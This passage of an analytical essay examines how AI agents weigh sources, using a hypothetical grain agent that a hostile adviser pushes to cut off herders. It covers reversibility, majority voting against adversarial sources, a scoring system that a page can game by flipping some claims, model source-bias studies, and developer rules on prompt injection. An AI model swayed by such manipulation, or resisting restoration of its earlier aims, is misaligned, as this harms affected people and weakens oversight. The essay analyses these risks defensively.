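Making changes reversible limits the harm from those that go through. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company added a principle that AI agents should minimize irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches. The grain agent could store the herders' 80 tonnes for a month instead of selling them to the adviser, so that the sale could still be stopped. But the herders could not undo a month without food, and stored grain can spoil.

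Changes in aims should be reversible too, but an agent with new aims has no reason to restore its old ones, so someone else would need to keep a copy of the week-eighteen aims and have the power to restore them. That person could also block an improvement that the earlier agent would have rejected.

Relying on several unrelated sources makes a successful attack less likely. Suppose three sources each have an independent 9% chance of being an adversary. The chance that at least two are adversaries is about 2.3%, so following the majority is much safer than relying on one source. But a majority rule also works against a source that sees a moral problem before the others do. If each honest source has only a 30% chance of recognizing an unpopular moral truth, a majority of three will recognize it about 22% of the time.

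*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a system that scores web pages by their agreement with one another before a language model summarizes them. To score a page, the system lists claims from the other pages, checks whether each page supports or contradicts them, and rewards agreement on the same claim. It then subtracts the agreement between pages' positions on *different* claims, so a page gains nothing by supporting every claim.

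In their model, when half the claims are true and both pages take a position on every claim, a page's expected score against another page is

0.5 × (informativeness of the page) × (informativeness of the other page)

Informativeness is the chance of supporting a true claim minus the chance of supporting a false one. A page that is 95% accurate has an informativeness of 0.9, and one that is 80% accurate has 0.6. Together they give a score of 0.27. If the better page deliberately reverses its position on one claim in twenty, chosen at random, the score falls only to 0.243. A threshold low enough to admit ordinary honest pages would also admit this one.

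Jiang and colleagues assume that pages make their mistakes independently and are informative on average. But moral opinions often come from a shared culture, so sources can agree because they have the same prejudice. If ten traders agree that the herders don't matter, the system may reward them for agreeing.

Asking for reasons takes time, and it favors sources that explain themselves well. A herder who knows what a hard winter is like may argue poorly, while the trader can prepare a polished argument. The people who followed AdviceAI's recommendations without reasons seem to have checked only for obvious faults, so the agent would also need someone to examine the reasons carefully, preferably without knowing who gave them.

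### Whether AI systems should weigh sources at all

Hiding the source's name from the person who checks the reasons raises the wider question of whether an AI system should consider who is speaking. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes two answers. On the *Platonic* approach, the system judges an argument only by its logic and evidence and treats information about the source as a distraction. On the *Liberal* approach, which Loi defends, the system may consider the source, but under explicit rules that people can inspect and challenge.

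Loi showed current AI systems the same arguments under different organizations' names, in a study with 2,976 usable ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans, but 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the two names produced almost the same rating (0.72 and 0.74). A general preference for one group would have produced a similar gap in both cases. The model probably rated the national-security argument lower under CODEPINK's name because it seemed out of character for that group, although the study didn't isolate that cause.

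In an earlier audit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one conversation that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, but in another it stressed the importance of considering the source. Loi objects more to the lack of a stated principle for choosing between these rules than to either rule.

Loi accepts that a claim's source does not matter when the claim can be checked directly, as with a mathematical proof. But most claims that AI systems receive are testimony, so the speaker's expertise and incentives matter. An agent that ignored sources could not use either the adviser's record on wheat or the evidence that the adviser wants cheap grain.

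The Platonic rule protects better against the claim about the herders, though. The adviser offered no argument, so an agent that ignored who was speaking would have no reason to believe the claim. The Liberal rule could achieve the same result if it separated the source's credibility from the argument's strength, which Loi thinks the models conflate. The adviser's record might then give the agent a reason to consider its argument without making the argument any stronger.

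Loi also thinks a claim can deserve more belief when the speaker gives something up by making it. A hostile adviser could exploit this by advising the reserve to refuse one small sale to traders, including the adviser itself, before raising the subject of the herders. Loi warns that an apparent sacrifice can be a persuasive tactic, and that its value as evidence depends on whether it is real. The adviser's sacrifice would be real but small compared with what it hoped to gain.

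### What developers' specifications cover

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, including how to treat material from other sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. An early version of the spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume that file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information.

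This is a good rule against prompt injection, since a command planted in a file would have no authority. But the grain adviser can influence the model without giving an instruction. "The herders' interests do not matter" is information, or looks like it, and the rule doesn't specify how much the model should believe it.

In October 2025, OpenAI relaxed the rule slightly, clarifying that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent needs this kind of permission to follow directions from a mapping tool. If the reserve's manager had connected the adviser as a tool, the agent might reasonably follow its advice on when to buy wheat. Cutting off the herders would probably fail both conditions, but an agent that the adviser had already persuaded might not recognize this.

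Anthropic takes a broader approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends its Claude models to have, and says that it directly shapes their behavior through training. Anthropic says it might also give Claude more specific guidance, such as advice on weighing search results of differing reliability.

The top level of OpenAI's chain of command in effect caps a source's influence at zero, because nothing in a conversation can override its rules. A user with a sound moral objection to one of those rules can't change it by persuading the model and has to persuade OpenAI to revise the Model Spec. OpenAI revises the document fairly often. It did so in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, among other things, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another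 update on October 29 that covers values, human intent and oversight. Revising the rules outside the conversation gives people time to examine a proposed change, but a source that won over the people who write the document could affect every model trained on it.
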